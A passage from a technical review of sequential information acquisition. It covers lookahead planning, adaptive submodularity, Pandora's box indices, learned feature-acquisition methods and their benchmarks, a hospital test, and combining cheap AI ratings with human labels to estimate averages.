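Some models allow a shorter description of the state. If the signals' errors are independent given the outcome, the buyer only needs to track which signals they have bought and the current probabilities of the possible outcomes. Two patients who have had the same tests and have the same probability of disease are then in the same state, even if their results differ. This greatly reduces the computation, though the problem remains intractable in general. If the variables are jointly normal, the error doesn't depend on the signals' values, so the state is just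 the set of signals bought.

### Limited lookahead

A buyer can also run the recursion for only a few steps, as if buying stopped there. Aronsson and Chehreghani call the number of steps the planning depth. The buyer makes only the first purchase in the plan, reads the result and plans again from the new state. Depth one is greedy buying, and depth two solves the example with Z0.

The amount of computation grows quickly with planning depth. With 20 yes-or-no signals, looking one step ahead means considering 40 combinations of purchase and result. Two steps means 1,520 and three steps means 54,720. Any fixed depth can also miss signals that are valuable only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when an odd number of three fair coins show heads, any two of the coins are worthless without the third, so a buyer who plans only two steps ahead will buy nothing at any positive price.

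A method that needs less computation looks for the best set of further signals as if the buyer had to commit to all of them now. The buyer then buys one signal from the set and repeats the search. Aronsson and colleagues derive this method by moving the choice of later signals outside the average over results. It can find the three coins, but it undervalues signals like Z0, which help only because their results guide what to buy next. In the example with Z0, all three pairs tie with an error of 0.5. Aronsson and colleagues suggest breaking ties either by a signal's value alone or by what it adds to the rest of its set, but both rules lead the buyer to start with Z1 or Z2 when Z0 is the right first purchase.

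*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) studies a buyer who takes noisy measurements of several items and then picks one. It calls a rule semi-myopic if the rule estimates the value of whole batches of measurements, chosen from a restricted set of batches. The paper's "blinkered" rule allows batches of any size, but all the measurements in a batch must be of the same item. The rule then takes one measurement from the best batch and recalculates, so the extra computation grows only in proportion to the budget.

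In one example, one item has a known value of 1 and the other has an unknown value with mean 0 and variance 1. Picking the unknown item yields 1 if its value is above 1 and 0 if it is below, while picking the known item yields 0.5. Each measurement has noise variance 5 and costs about 0.0014. A single measurement is worth only about 0.0004 because it will almost never change the choice, so a greedy buyer picks the known item without measuring anything. Three measurements are worth about 0.0062 and cost 0.0043, so the blinkered rule starts measuring.

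In simulations with two items and up to five measurements, the blinkered rule did better than the greedy one in 15 of 16 combinations of noise and price and tied in the other. The largest average improvement was about 0.3, out of a possible 0.5. With four items and up to ten measurements, it did better in 13 combinations, tied in one and did very slightly worse in two. The items' values were independent in these tests. The rule would not help with Z0, because the buyer there has to combine different signals.

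With thousands of possible measurements, estimating their values to choose one can cost more than taking it. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, keep the old estimates and treat them as increasingly uncertain as new results arrive. They recalculate an estimate only when the new figure is likely enough to change the next choice to justify the computing time. In two test problems, this saved a lot of computation and lowered the reward only slightly.

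### Adaptive submodularity

Greedy buying of fixed sets has a guarantee when returns diminish. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend it to sequential buying with a stronger condition. Let Δ(j | s) be the expected gain from buying Zj in state s. The gain is adaptive submodular if

Δ(j | s) ≥ Δ(j | s′) whenever s′ contains everything in s and possibly more.

This condition must hold for every result the buyer might see, whereas ordinary submodularity concerns averages over results. If it holds and no purchase ever has a negative expected gain, a greedy buyer who takes k signals achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best sequential rule achieves with k. A greedy buyer who takes 2k signals achieves at least 86% of that same value. If prices differ, the buyer ranks signals by expected gain divided by price.

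A weaker guarantee holds when the gains are estimated with moderate error. If every purchase has at least half the largest gain available, the buyer is still guaranteed 39% of the best policy's expected value. The condition also saves computing time. A gain calculated earlier is an upper limit on the current gain, so the buyer doesn't need to recalculate it for any signal whose earlier gain is already below the best new one. In two sensor problems, this made Golovin and Krause's greedy algorithm about 4 to 40 times as fast.

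Placing sensors that may turn out to be broken, for example, meets the condition because each new sensor adds less coverage as the number of working sensors grows, whichever ones have failed.

Diagnosis can meet it too, if the buyer chooses the right score. Suppose each possible illness fixes the result of every test. Among the illnesses still possible, let those that would give a positive result have total prior probability a, and the rest b. The test is positive with probability a/(a + b), which eliminates b, and otherwise eliminates a. The expected probability eliminated is

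2ab / (a + b)

This can only fall as earlier tests reduce a or b, so ruling out illnesses has diminishing returns along every path.

Squared error and entropy do not have this property in general. In the example with Z0, buying Z1 first lowers the error by 0.25, but buying it after Z0 has shown that Y equals Z1 lowers the error by 1. For entropy, Aronsson and colleagues report that the property fails even when the signals' errors are independent, the case in which information gain is submodular for fixed sets. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate test for a rare disease, the expected gain falls from 0.026 nats for the first test to 0.019 for the second. But after a positive first result, the expected gain from the second test is 0.29 nats.

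Without the condition, there may be no good substitute for exact planning. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunts", problems in which the states of some items together encode where the reward is. The example with Z0 is a treasure hunt in which Z0 is the only clue. Golovin and Krause prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best value in such problems. This fraction shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of items.

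### Many readings from the same sources

Short-sighted buying is easier to defend when the buyer will take a long series of noisy readings. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (Kujala, 2016) shows that, when estimating fixed unknown parameters from such a series, choosing the reading with the largest expected information gain each time eventually does as well as any other strategy. The measure of performance is the determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which reflects the volume of the region where the true parameters may lie.

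The same holds when readings have different and possibly random costs, if the buyer chooses the reading with the highest ratio of expected gain to expected cost and progress is measured against total spending. Kujala's proof requires that the probability of each reading vary smoothly with the parameters and that, for any two parameter values, some reading can distinguish them. The result concerns the limit of many readings, so it gives little assurance when a doctor can afford only two scans. It also treats the parameters jointly, while a buyer may care about only one.

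Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, obtain stronger results for normal variables. Each reading from a source is a fixed weighted sum of unknown quantities plus fresh noise, and the buyer cares about one quantity. Since the readings' values don't affect the remaining variance, the buyer can plan how many times to use each source without waiting for results. If the best way to divide t readings among the sources never gives any source fewer readings as t grows, a greedy buyer reaches the best division at every step. Greedy buying is then optimal whenever the buyer stops, for any payoff that depends on the quantity the buyer cares about.

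The best number of readings to take from a source can fall as the budget grows. In one example with three sources, the best five readings are four from source 1 and one from source 2. The best six are three from source 1, two from source 2 and one from source 3, because sources 2 and 3 complement each other. A buyer who has already taken the best five cannot return a reading from source 1, so one more purchase cannot produce the best six.

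Liang and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears in three situations:

- The buyer takes readings in large enough blocks and chooses each block as a whole.
- The problem is separable, which roughly means that a reading from one source doesn't change how the others compare. One case is a biased source together with a separate source for each of its biases.
- The buyer has already taken enough readings. For almost all choices of the weights, the best strategy becomes greedy after some finite time.

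Readings gradually remove the correlations in the buyer's beliefs that make sources complement each other. For instance, once the buyer knows a source's bias fairly well, another reading of that bias does little to make the source more useful. The block size that the proof requires can be much larger than necessary. When the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities with variance 1, each with its own source and noise variance 1, the formula gives a block size of 84. Greedy buying is optimal in this case with blocks of any size.

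*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019), a follow-up, lets the buyer divide attention continuously. A full unit of attention to a quantity gives a reading with noise variance 1, and half a unit gives noise variance 2. If the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities with variances 6 and 1, the buyer should study the more uncertain one until its variance falls to 1, which takes 5/6 of a unit, and then split attention equally. When the outcome is a positively weighted sum of two quantities, one such schedule is best for every payoff if and only if the sum of the quantities' covariances with the outcome is not negative.

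The condition fails, for example, when Y = A + 4B, where A has variance 10, B has variance 1 and their covariance is −3. The covariances of A and B with Y are then −2 and 1. A buyer with a tenth of a unit of attention should study only A, which lowers the error from 2 to 1.8, while a buyer with a whole unit should study only B, which lowers it to 1.5. A greedy buyer with a whole unit gives the first quarter to A and the rest to B, and ends with an error of 1.52. The loss is small here, but the best signal to study first depends on when the buyer will stop.

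### Learning traps

The 2017 results assume that the buyer needs every source to learn the outcome completely. Liang and Mu (2018) drop this assumption in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* and consider a succession of buyers, such as researchers in one field. Each buyer sees all earlier results, takes one new reading and makes a forecast, with no reason to consider how the reading might help later buyers.

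Suppose there are three sources, each with noise variance 1. A direct source reads Y. A mixed source reads 3Y + b, where b is an unknown bias independent of Y. A calibration source reads b alone. One third of a mixed reading estimates Y with error variance (Var(b) + 1)/9. If Var(b) is above 8, this is more than the direct reading's error variance of 1, and the first buyer prefers the direct source, since a calibration reading alone gives no information about Y. The direct reading leaves the uncertainty about b unchanged, so every later buyer faces the same comparison.

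The buyers would do better to use the mixed and calibration sources together. If Y has variance 1 and b has variance 9, two direct readings leave an error of 0.33, while one mixed and one calibration reading leave 0.17. In the long run, buyers in the trap need 2.25 times as many readings to reach the same accuracy. Replacing the 3 in the mixed source with a larger number can make the loss arbitrarily large, but buyers then fall into the trap only if they start out more uncertain about b.

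More readings do not help, because the buyers never take the ones that would reveal b. Liang and Mu prove that traps cannot occur if every way of learning Y completely requires as many sources as there are unknown quantities, provided one combination of sources is the fastest. Buyers then learn about the biases even if they only want to learn Y. The condition on the number of sources typically holds if the sources' weights are random, but a single unbiased source breaks it, and such sources are common in practice.

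One remedy is to give buyers free information about the bias, b. In the example, one free calibration reading lowers the variance of b from 9 to 0.9. The next two buyers then choose the mixed source, and the third buys a calibration reading because uncertainty about b has become the main obstacle. Another remedy is to reward each buyer for a forecast based on several of their own readings, so that they gain from learning about b.

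### Pandora's boxes

In the Pandora's box problem, the best sequential rule is simple even though one-step buying fails. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening box i costs ci and reveals a prize vi, and the searcher can keep one prize from the opened boxes. The prizes are independent, and the searcher knows their distributions. Martin Weitzman solved the problem in 1979, and *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reviews later work. One application is hiring, where opening a box means interviewing a candidate.

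Weitzman gives each box an index σi that solves

ci = E( max(vi − σi, 0) )

A searcher who already has a prize worth σi is indifferent between stopping and opening box i. The rule is to open boxes from the highest index down and stop once the best prize found exceeds every remaining index. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that the searcher computes each index as if that box were the only one.

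In Weitzman's example, box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal chance. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A's index σ solves 0.5 × (100 − σ) = 15, which gives 70. B's index solves 0.2 × (240 − σ) = 20, which gives 140. The searcher should therefore open B first, keep the 240 if it is there, and otherwise open A. This earns 78 on average after costs.

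A searcher who looks only one step ahead starts with A, which is worth 62.5 on average after its cost, compared with 28 for B. B is still worth opening whatever A contains, so this searcher always pays for both boxes and earns 75 on average. A searcher who opens B first sometimes doesn't need to open A.

A later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Beyhaghi and Cai describe, explains why the index works. The cost of opening a box equals the expected part of its prize above σi. On average, then, paying the cost is like opening the box for free but receiving at most σi. Capped this way, the prize is worth 55 or 70 in box A and 0 or 140 in box B. The larger of the two capped prizes has an expected value of 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, and no strategy can beat this. Weitzman's rule achieves it because the searcher always takes a prize that turns out to be above its box's index.

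The result depends on the searcher having to open a box before taking its prize. If the searcher can take A unopened, the best plan is to open B and take A unopened if B is empty, which earns 90. With many boxes, this version is NP-hard. A searcher who decides in advance which boxes they would take unopened can still get at least 80% of the best value.

Weitzman's rule can fail when the boxes' contents are correlated, because opening one box then changes the beliefs about the others. Suppose one of two large boxes contains 100 and the other is empty, and each costs 30 to open. A third box costs 5 and contains a coin worth 0 or 1, and the coin's value shows which large box holds the 100. The large boxes have an index of 40 and the coin box has an index of −4.5, so the rule starts with a large box and earns 55 on average after costs. Opening the coin box first earns 65. Like Z0, the coin is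 worth almost nothing in itself, and an index based only on a box's own prize leaves out what opening that box reveals about the others.

Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, recompute the indices after each opening. In their version, the boxes contain prices and the searcher minimises the price paid plus the opening costs. If the searcher updates only on the fact that the search has not stopped, the total is at most 4.428 times that of the best rule with a fixed opening order. If the searcher updates on the exact values found, the proven bound is 5.828 times. Neither bound is relative to the best fully sequential plan, which is intractable to find. Recomputing would not help with the coin, since a large box would still have the best index at the start.

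## Learning a selection rule from data

The backward recursion and Weitzman's rule both assume the buyer knows the probability of every result. In practice, the buyer has to learn those probabilities from past cases, or learn a rule that doesn't need them. What the buyer can learn depends on who chose the signals in those cases.

### Complete records and selective ones

A complete record contains the outcome and the value of every signal, including the expensive ones. An analyst can replay any selection rule on it by hiding the expensive signals, then revealing each one the rule selects until the rule stops. The replay gives the forecast the rule would have produced, provided that buying a signal changes nothing else. One record with 20 expensive signals also yields more than a million training examples, one for each set of signals a buyer might hold. Aronsson and colleagues report that most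 methods assume complete records for training, so signals cost money only once the rule is in use. A small part of the literature studies buyers who must pay for signals while they are still learning.

Most hospital records are incomplete, and past doctors decided what is missing. Suppose a scan lowers the squared error by 8 in severe cases and by 2 in mild ones, and the two are equally common. If doctors scanned 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, the average benefit among scanned patients is 7.4, while the average over all patients is 5. When the records show severity, the analyst can weight each scanned patient by one over the probability of a scan at that severity, which brings the estimate back to 5. This correction fails if the doctors judged severity from something they never wrote down. It also fails if they never scanned a mild case, because there are then no scanned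 mild cases to weight.

Buying signals to train a model differs from buying them to make a prediction. A medical test bought to complete a training record can improve every later prediction, so it may be worth far more than the same test bought at prediction time, which helps only one patient. Work on buying signals for training usually assumes that all signals will be available once the model is in use. The methods below instead assume that the training records are complete and that signals are costly at prediction time.

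### How the methods choose

Decision trees are the oldest learned selection rules. Each branching point tests one signal, so a patient pays only for the tests on one path, which is at most three in a tree with seven tests on three levels. Around 1990, researchers began to account for test prices when building trees. Once a tree is trained, choosing the next test only requires following a branch. But the usual algorithms are greedy, picking one split at a time. Each split also divides the data, so after ten levels of yes-or-no splits, 10,000 records leave an average of about ten per branch. Averaging many trees improves the forecast, but different trees require different tests, which raises the cost.

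Most newer methods use a neural network that can forecast from any subset of signals. For each signal, the network usually receives the value, or a zero if the buyer doesn't have it, and a marker that shows whether the buyer has it. Without the marker, a missing value would look the same as a value of zero.

Generative methods also train a second model, the generator, which simulates the signals the buyer has not seen. EDDI, published in 2019, works this way, and so does the version of the gain-minus-cost rule that Bingham tests. To value a blood panel, these methods use the generator to draw 50 plausible results given what the buyer knows. The classifier then makes a forecast for each result, and the average entropy of these forecasts estimates the uncertainty that would remain after buying the panel. With 30 panels on offer, choosing the first purchase takes 1,500 forecasts. The generator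 has to learn how the signals vary together, which can be harder than predicting the outcome, and its mistakes carry over into the estimated gains. EDDI and the version Bingham tests also look only one purchase ahead.

AACO, a practical version of the acquisition conditioned oracle, replaces the generator with past cases. With Aronsson and Chehreghani's settings, it finds 5 to 20 training cases that resemble the current one and uses them to estimate the loss after buying each of 1,000 candidate sets. It buys one signal from the best set and then searches again. Like the set-based search in the previous section, it can undervalue a signal such as Z0, whose only use is to identify the useful signal.

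A network can also learn the gains directly, without simulating any signals. DIME, from 2024, trains one network to forecast and another to predict how much the forecast's loss will fall after each possible purchase. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance and a test is right 80% of the time. Before the test, the forecast gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.8 in 80% of records and 0.2 in the others. The logarithmic loss falls by 0.47 in the first group and rises by 0.92 in the second, an average fall of 0.19 nats, which is the test's information gain. For squared error, the network would instead learn the average of

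(Y − m(s))² − (Y − m(s, Zj))²

among cases in the same state s. This is the expected fall in error from buying Zj with the predictor m.

At prediction time, DIME needs only one pass through the gain network per purchase, and it can handle a new price or budget without retraining that network. Two related methods, GDFS and DiFA, train a network to pick the signal that leaves the lowest loss after one purchase, without estimating gains. All three methods are greedy, so they miss signals such as Z0 that have no immediate gain, and more training data would only make them pass over these signals more consistently.

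Reinforcement learning can plan further ahead. In training, the rule buys signals on replayed records, pays for each one, and receives the negative of the forecast error when it stops. Training adjusts a network to raise the average total reward, and at prediction time that network chooses the next signal or stops. The objective is in principle the same as in the backward recursion, but one final error has to serve as feedback on a whole series of purchases, so the training signal is noisy. Designers often add a reward for each fall in uncertainty, but *AFABench* warns that such rewards can push the rule back towards greedy buying.

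### Gradients through the whole sequence

Aronsson and Chehreghani avoid much of this noise by making fuller use of complete records. Training a network means following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Complete records contain the value of every signal, so the only obstacle to computing the gradient is the choice between signals, which jumps from one signal to another. Their method, NM-PPG, computes the gradient as if the choice were a mixture, such as 70% of one test and 30% of another, so that the final error varies smoothly with every earlier choice.

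In practice, a test is bought whole or not at all, so a network trained on mixtures that include, say, 30% of a blood test might come to depend on inputs it won't get in real use. NM-PPG therefore makes whole purchases when it runs through a record and uses the mixtures only to compute the gradient. This keeps training closer to real use but makes the gradient approximate.

The decision to stop needs similar treatment. During training, the method continues to the last possible purchase and weights the forecast at each step by the probability that the rule would have stopped there. If the rule has a 0.2 probability of stopping at the first opportunity, a 0.5 probability at the second if it gets that far, and must stop at the third, the three forecasts get weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One backward pass adjusts every decision, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of purchases,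 whereas planning separately from each state would make it grow with the square of that number.

The mixtures become sharper over five stages of training. Sharp mixtures are closer to real choices, but they make the gradient noisier, especially when the network is still undecided between several signals in a row. When Aronsson and Chehreghani removed parts of the method, performance fell most clearly without the bonus that keeps the rule from settling too early on a few signals. Removing the staged sharpening or the whole purchases sometimes made no difference. In their experiments, they trained a separate rule for each price or budget, which takes more computation.

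### Two benchmarks that partly disagree

*AFABench* compares ten methods on 11 classification datasets, including medical records, images, bank marketing and particle physics. In the main experiments, every signal costs the same and all methods use the same predictor.

When acquiring features had a cost, the greedy methods GDFS, DIME and EDDI were often among the best. Planning ahead clearly helped on three datasets, where AACO did well: a clinical trial, images of clothing, and the synthetic problem CUBE-NM. The reinforcement-learning methods generally did not match AACO, except for JAFA on intensive-care records. Some of them also varied a lot between runs.

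With a budget limit on each case, a fixed set of signals performed among the best on the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive-care datasets. Choosing signals case by case was much more useful on the clinical trial, the clothing images and CUBE, a simpler relative of CUBE-NM. So for some real problems, a buyer can skip learning an adaptive rule.

CUBE-NM shows how large the benefit of planning can be. Its features come in blocks of ten, and only one block is informative in each case. A context signal identifies that block but carries no information about the class. With five blocks and no noise, a greedy rule needs an average of 8.9 acquisitions to be certain of the class, while the best rule needs 3.25. With only one block, the averages are 2.44 and 2.25. In the experiments with a limit on each case, OL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2019, was the only one of four methods examined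 in detail that consistently acquired the context signal, though not always first.

Aronsson and Chehreghani compared NM-PPG with seven other methods on 12 datasets, using five random seeds. They scored each method by the average height of its curve of performance against cost, measuring performance by accuracy when the classes were about equally common and by macro-F1 otherwise. A class's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

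| Method | How it looks ahead | Synthetic data, price | Real data, price | Synthetic data, per-case limit | Real data, per-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | Gradient through the sequence | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL | Reinforcement learning | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| OL | Reinforcement learning | 0.876 | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.594 |
| SEFA | Approximately | 0.873 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
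| AACO | Approximately | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |
| GDFS | One step | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |
| DiFA | One step | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.436 | 0.681 |
| DIME | One step | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.453 | 0.671 |

NM-PPG had the highest overall average under both kinds of budget. With a price, it averaged 0.768 across all 12 datasets, compared with 0.676 for GDFS, the best greedy method. About five sixths of that lead comes from the four synthetic datasets, which include signals useful only for choosing later ones. On real data with a per-case limit, the lead over GDFS was only 0.003. Planning ahead therefore helped little on most real datasets in this comparison, although NM-PPG had an advantage with a price on the breast-cancer and mortality data.

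Even NM-PPG's advantage when signals have a price should be treated with some caution. GDFS, DiFA and SEFA have no stopping rule, so Aronsson and Chehreghani added one that stops when the forecast is certain enough. NM-PPG instead learned when to stop by weighing accuracy against price. It also refined its predictor on the sets of signals it was buying, so some of its lead may come from better forecasts rather than better purchases.

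Reinforcement learning looks stronger here than in *AFABench*, mainly because of GSMRL, which that benchmark did not include. It was weak on images, where each of 784 pixels is acquired separately. With a price on acquisition, OL scored 0.389 on handwritten digits, against 0.698 for GDFS and 0.707 for NM-PPG.

The two studies' results differ most for AACO. It was one of the best methods with a price in *AFABench*, including on CUBE-NM, but had the lowest overall average in the later study. The later version of CUBE-NM adds noise and splits the context signal into five cheaper ones, which may explain part of the difference but doesn't explain AACO's weak results on real data. The choice of datasets and implementation details can evidently change the ranking, so a buyer should replay several methods, including a fixed set and a greedy rule, on their own records.

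### A test on hospital admissions

Bingham tested the gain-minus-cost rule on 202,971 admissions to one hospital. The task was to identify which of 21 acute conditions a patient had. Vital signs were free, and the rule could choose from 30 panels of tests at Medicare prices, with a budget of $30 per patient. All 30 panels together would cost $408.80. The main results are averages over five random seeds.

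| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain minus cost | 0.180 | 26.5% | $27.07 |
| AACO-NN | 0.169 | 24.4% | $24.28 |
| AACO | 0.162 | 23.3% | $23.48 |
| CAE | 0.145 | 23.1% | $23.31 |
| Permutation | 0.101 | 19.2% | $25.14 |
| EDDI | 0.061 | 12.3% | $3.35 |
| DIME | 0.027 | 10.3% | $0.89 |
| OL | 0.018 | 9.9% | $0.00 |

The rule had the highest macro-F1, at 6.6% of the price of all the panels, but that score was only 0.180. The comparison has no method that buys every panel, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy is lost by buying fewer. In a separate analysis, the tests removed only about 7% of the initial uncertainty about the condition. Bingham presents the rule as an economical way to gather information and does not claim that it is generally more accurate.

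The closest competitor, a variant of AACO called AACO-NN, trailed by 0.011, about the same as the standard deviation between seeds for either method. The lead over CAE is harder to judge. The averages in the table differ by 0.035, but Bingham's resampling of individual test cases gives a difference of 0.006, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.008. The gain-minus-cost rule is ahead on both figures, but they cannot both describe the same comparison. The size of the lead matters because CAE is a fixed-set method in *AFABench*, the source of most of the baselines. If Bingham used it in the same way, the smaller figure would mean that adapting the tests to each patient added very little.

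The large leads over EDDI, DIME and OL mostly reflect the early stopping described earlier. Bingham had not tuned those three methods for these prices and rare conditions. He suggests that AACO kept buying because it was trained by reinforcement learning under a firm budget. This explanation is doubtful because both benchmarks describe AACO as a search over similar past cases, without reinforcement learning.

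The main test also let every rule buy any result from the admission, even one that arrived days later. Doctors may have ordered a late test because they already suspected the diagnosis. Bingham therefore ran a second, smaller test on 64,766 admissions, using only results from the first 12 hours. The rule scored 0.188 at an average cost of $17.28. EDDI scored 0.170 at $22.12, CAE 0.151 at $24.40 and DIME 0.102 at $25.73. This is better evidence for the rule because EDDI and DIME, which had bought almost nothing in the main test, now bought results too. Their failure in the main test was therefore not inherent in the methods.

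A breakdown of the savings on 2,000 patients separates the effect of penalizing price from the effect of stopping early. Ordering panels by information alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.194 at $29.05. Subtracting the price from each score but still spending up to the limit gave 0.190 at $28.52, so the penalty did not improve the choice of panels. Stopping when no score was positive lowered spending to $20.31 and macro-F1 to 0.176. The main result used a different stopping rule, based on how certain the forecast was, which gave 0.189 at $28.53 on these patients.

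On two smaller medical datasets, the rule scored higher than random purchases when the budget was small, but lower when it covered every panel. With $5 to spend on diagnosing kidney disease, the rule had a macro-F1 of 0.903, compared with 0.688 for random purchases. In intensive care, random purchases used the full $74 and scored 0.671, while the rule stopped after $22.10 on average and scored 0.625.

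### Errors in the forecasts and in the gains

A generative method that uses its own predictor to estimate gains can be wrong about both the forecast and the value of improving it. In the earlier example, Y and the noise in a reading both have variance 1, so the best forecast is half the reading and lowers the squared error by 0.5. Suppose the predictor overreacts and forecasts 0.7 times the reading. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.98, so a buyer who takes this variance as the gain will conclude that the reading removes almost all the error. The true error after buying it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, a gain of only 0.42. If a second signal has a true gain of 0.6 and the predictor handles it correctly, the buyer will choose the first signal even though the second is better.

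The analyst can avoid this mistake by measuring errors against known outcomes in records held back from training. The measured gain of the first reading would be about 0.42, even with the flawed predictor. DIME's gain network also learns from measured losses, though it can still make errors when it generalises from the training records.

Bingham separates three sources of error in the gain-minus-cost rule: the simulated results, the classifier, and the limited number of simulations. More simulations reduce only the last. In one test, going from 5 to 50 simulations per panel cut that error from 0.053 to 0.017 nats, and 200 cut it to 0.008. On the hospital data, macro-F1 showed no clear trend between 5 and 50 simulations. Better models may therefore matter more than more simulations at each purchase.

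Random errors in the estimated gains also distort the decision to stop buying tests. Suppose 30 tests each have a true gain of 0.09 and a price equivalent to 0.10, so none is worth buying. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest estimate will average about 0.13, and the rule will usually buy a test. Ranking cases by measured benefit creates the same bias, and checking the estimates on fresh records reveals it in both situations.

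### Why one history is not enough

The value of information is an average over all the results a purchase could return. Even a perfect record of a single purchase contains only the result that occurred, so it is not enough to calculate what that purchase was worth beforehand.

Suppose the probability of a recession is 50%, and it rises to 60% when a company announces that it will cut investment. If the chance of a cut was 50%, the probability of a recession would have fallen to 40% without a cut, because the two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances, must average to 50%. Learning the company's decision therefore reduced expected squared error by 0.01. If the chance of a cut was 80%, the probability of a recession would have fallen to 10% without a cut, and the reduction was 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. An observer who sees only the rise from 50% to 60% cannot tell these cases apart.

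*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models find useful questions. Each model received a prediction-market question, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, and up to ten news articles. It then proposed a smaller question, called a crux, whose answer should arrive within 30 days and change the forecast. Dai and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the market price changed between the 24 hours before and after the answer. If prices are correct probabilities, the average divergence equals the expected fall in entropy.

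This average is meaningful over many cruxes, because unusual results then occur about as often as they should. Dai and colleagues therefore score models rather than individual cruxes. Across 293 market questions, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per crux. Picking a random time in the same period gave 0.007 bits, since prices move for many reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, with 0.014 and 0.013 bits, but the other five models did not reliably beat it. The largest price move in each period, which nobody could have picked in advance, averaged 0.129 bits. All eight models are older than the strongest now available.

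The wording of a crux can matter as much as its subject. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, one model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits around the arrests and by only 0.002 bits around the charges four days later. These movements were measured after the events, so they do not show that the first question was worth almost 70 times as much in advance. Unrelated news on the same day can also move the price.

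A gain network also has trouble learning about rare states, even when every record is complete. The fall in error in one patient's record is only one noisy sample, so estimating the test's value for the next patient requires averaging over many similar patients.

### Rules that carry over to new problems

The hospital test and both benchmarks train and evaluate each rule on cases from the same dataset. *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model* (Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos, 2026) studies rules that can be applied to a new dataset. Its method, SALVES, trains a value model on earlier tasks in which all the hidden information is known, so the gain from adding each candidate to a set can be measured or approximated. The model learns to predict this gain and then scores the candidates in a new task without retraining.

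This works only if the inputs to the value model mean the same thing in every task. A candidate's similarity to those already chosen can be computed in both a medical task and a satellite-image task, whereas a raw blood-pressure reading has no counterpart in the second. SALVES then chooses a set with high predicted gains and little repetition. It can either add a bonus for candidates that differ from each other or allow at most one from each group of similar candidates. The second option needs no search, because the best set consists of the top candidate from each of the highest-scoring groups.

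Lejeune Herman and colleagues also show why a classifier can't simply estimate these gains itself when the buyer is paying for labels to improve it. Let q be the true class probabilities of an unlabelled case and q̂ the classifier's estimates. To a first approximation, the expected gain from the label is

a · (q̂ − q)

where a depends on the case and the current classifier, but not on the label. The buyer doesn't know q. Putting q̂ in its place gives a gain of zero for every case, so the classifier's own probabilities cannot show which labels would correct its mistakes. Earlier tasks with known labels can show what such mistakes tend to look like.

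The tests of SALVES covered choosing images to label, spectral bands for a sensor, input variables for a model, and changes to an experimental design. The value model carried over to new classes, datasets and sensors, and from synthetic to real data. On average, SALVES matched or outperformed methods designed for each application, and it needed substantially fewer spectral bands for the same accuracy.

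The transfer depends on gains being related to the inputs in similar ways in the old and new tasks. If uncertain cases were the most useful ones in training, the model will favour them again, even where they are uncertain only because of noise. SALVES also chooses greedily from one round of purchases to the next. Two of its applications, choosing spectral bands and input variables, produce one fixed set for a whole dataset, so they do not show that a rule for ordering tests patient by patient would work in another hospital. Bingham's rule has not yet been tested in another hospital.

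## Buying labels to estimate an average

The rules in the last section help a hospital decide which tests to buy to diagnose each patient. A buyer may instead want a single number for a whole population, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would find acceptable. A small AI model can rate every answer for almost nothing, but it makes mistakes, and human ratings cost too much to buy for them all. The buyer has to decide which answers to send to a person and how to combine the two kinds of rating.

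### Correcting the cheap ratings

Write G for the cheap rating and H for the expensive one. The target is the average of H over all cases. The cheap signals X now include G, and the buyer buys H with probability s(x), using a random draw. Let ξ be 1 if the buyer buys H and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all n cases of

G + (H − G) ξ / s(X)

The first term averages the cheap ratings, and the second estimates how far off they are. The buyer sees the gap H − G only after asking a person, so each observed gap is divided by s(X), the probability of asking, to account for similar cases where the buyer didn't ask. Suppose an answer has a cheap rating of G = 0.7 and a human rating of H = 1, and the buyer asks a person with probability 0.2. The answer's entry in the average is 0.7 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.2 if the buyer asks and 0.7 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1, which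 equals H.

The same happens for any value of G, because ξ/s(X) averages 1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the cheap rater is useless. However, s(x) must be known, and it must be above zero wherever G could be wrong. If some people refuse to answer for reasons the buyer can't see, the true probabilities of getting a label differ from s(x), and the estimate may be biased. The buyer also can't train the cheap rater on a label and then use that label to check it. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) allow the rater to improve as labels arrive, provided that G and s(x) for each case depend only on earlier labels.

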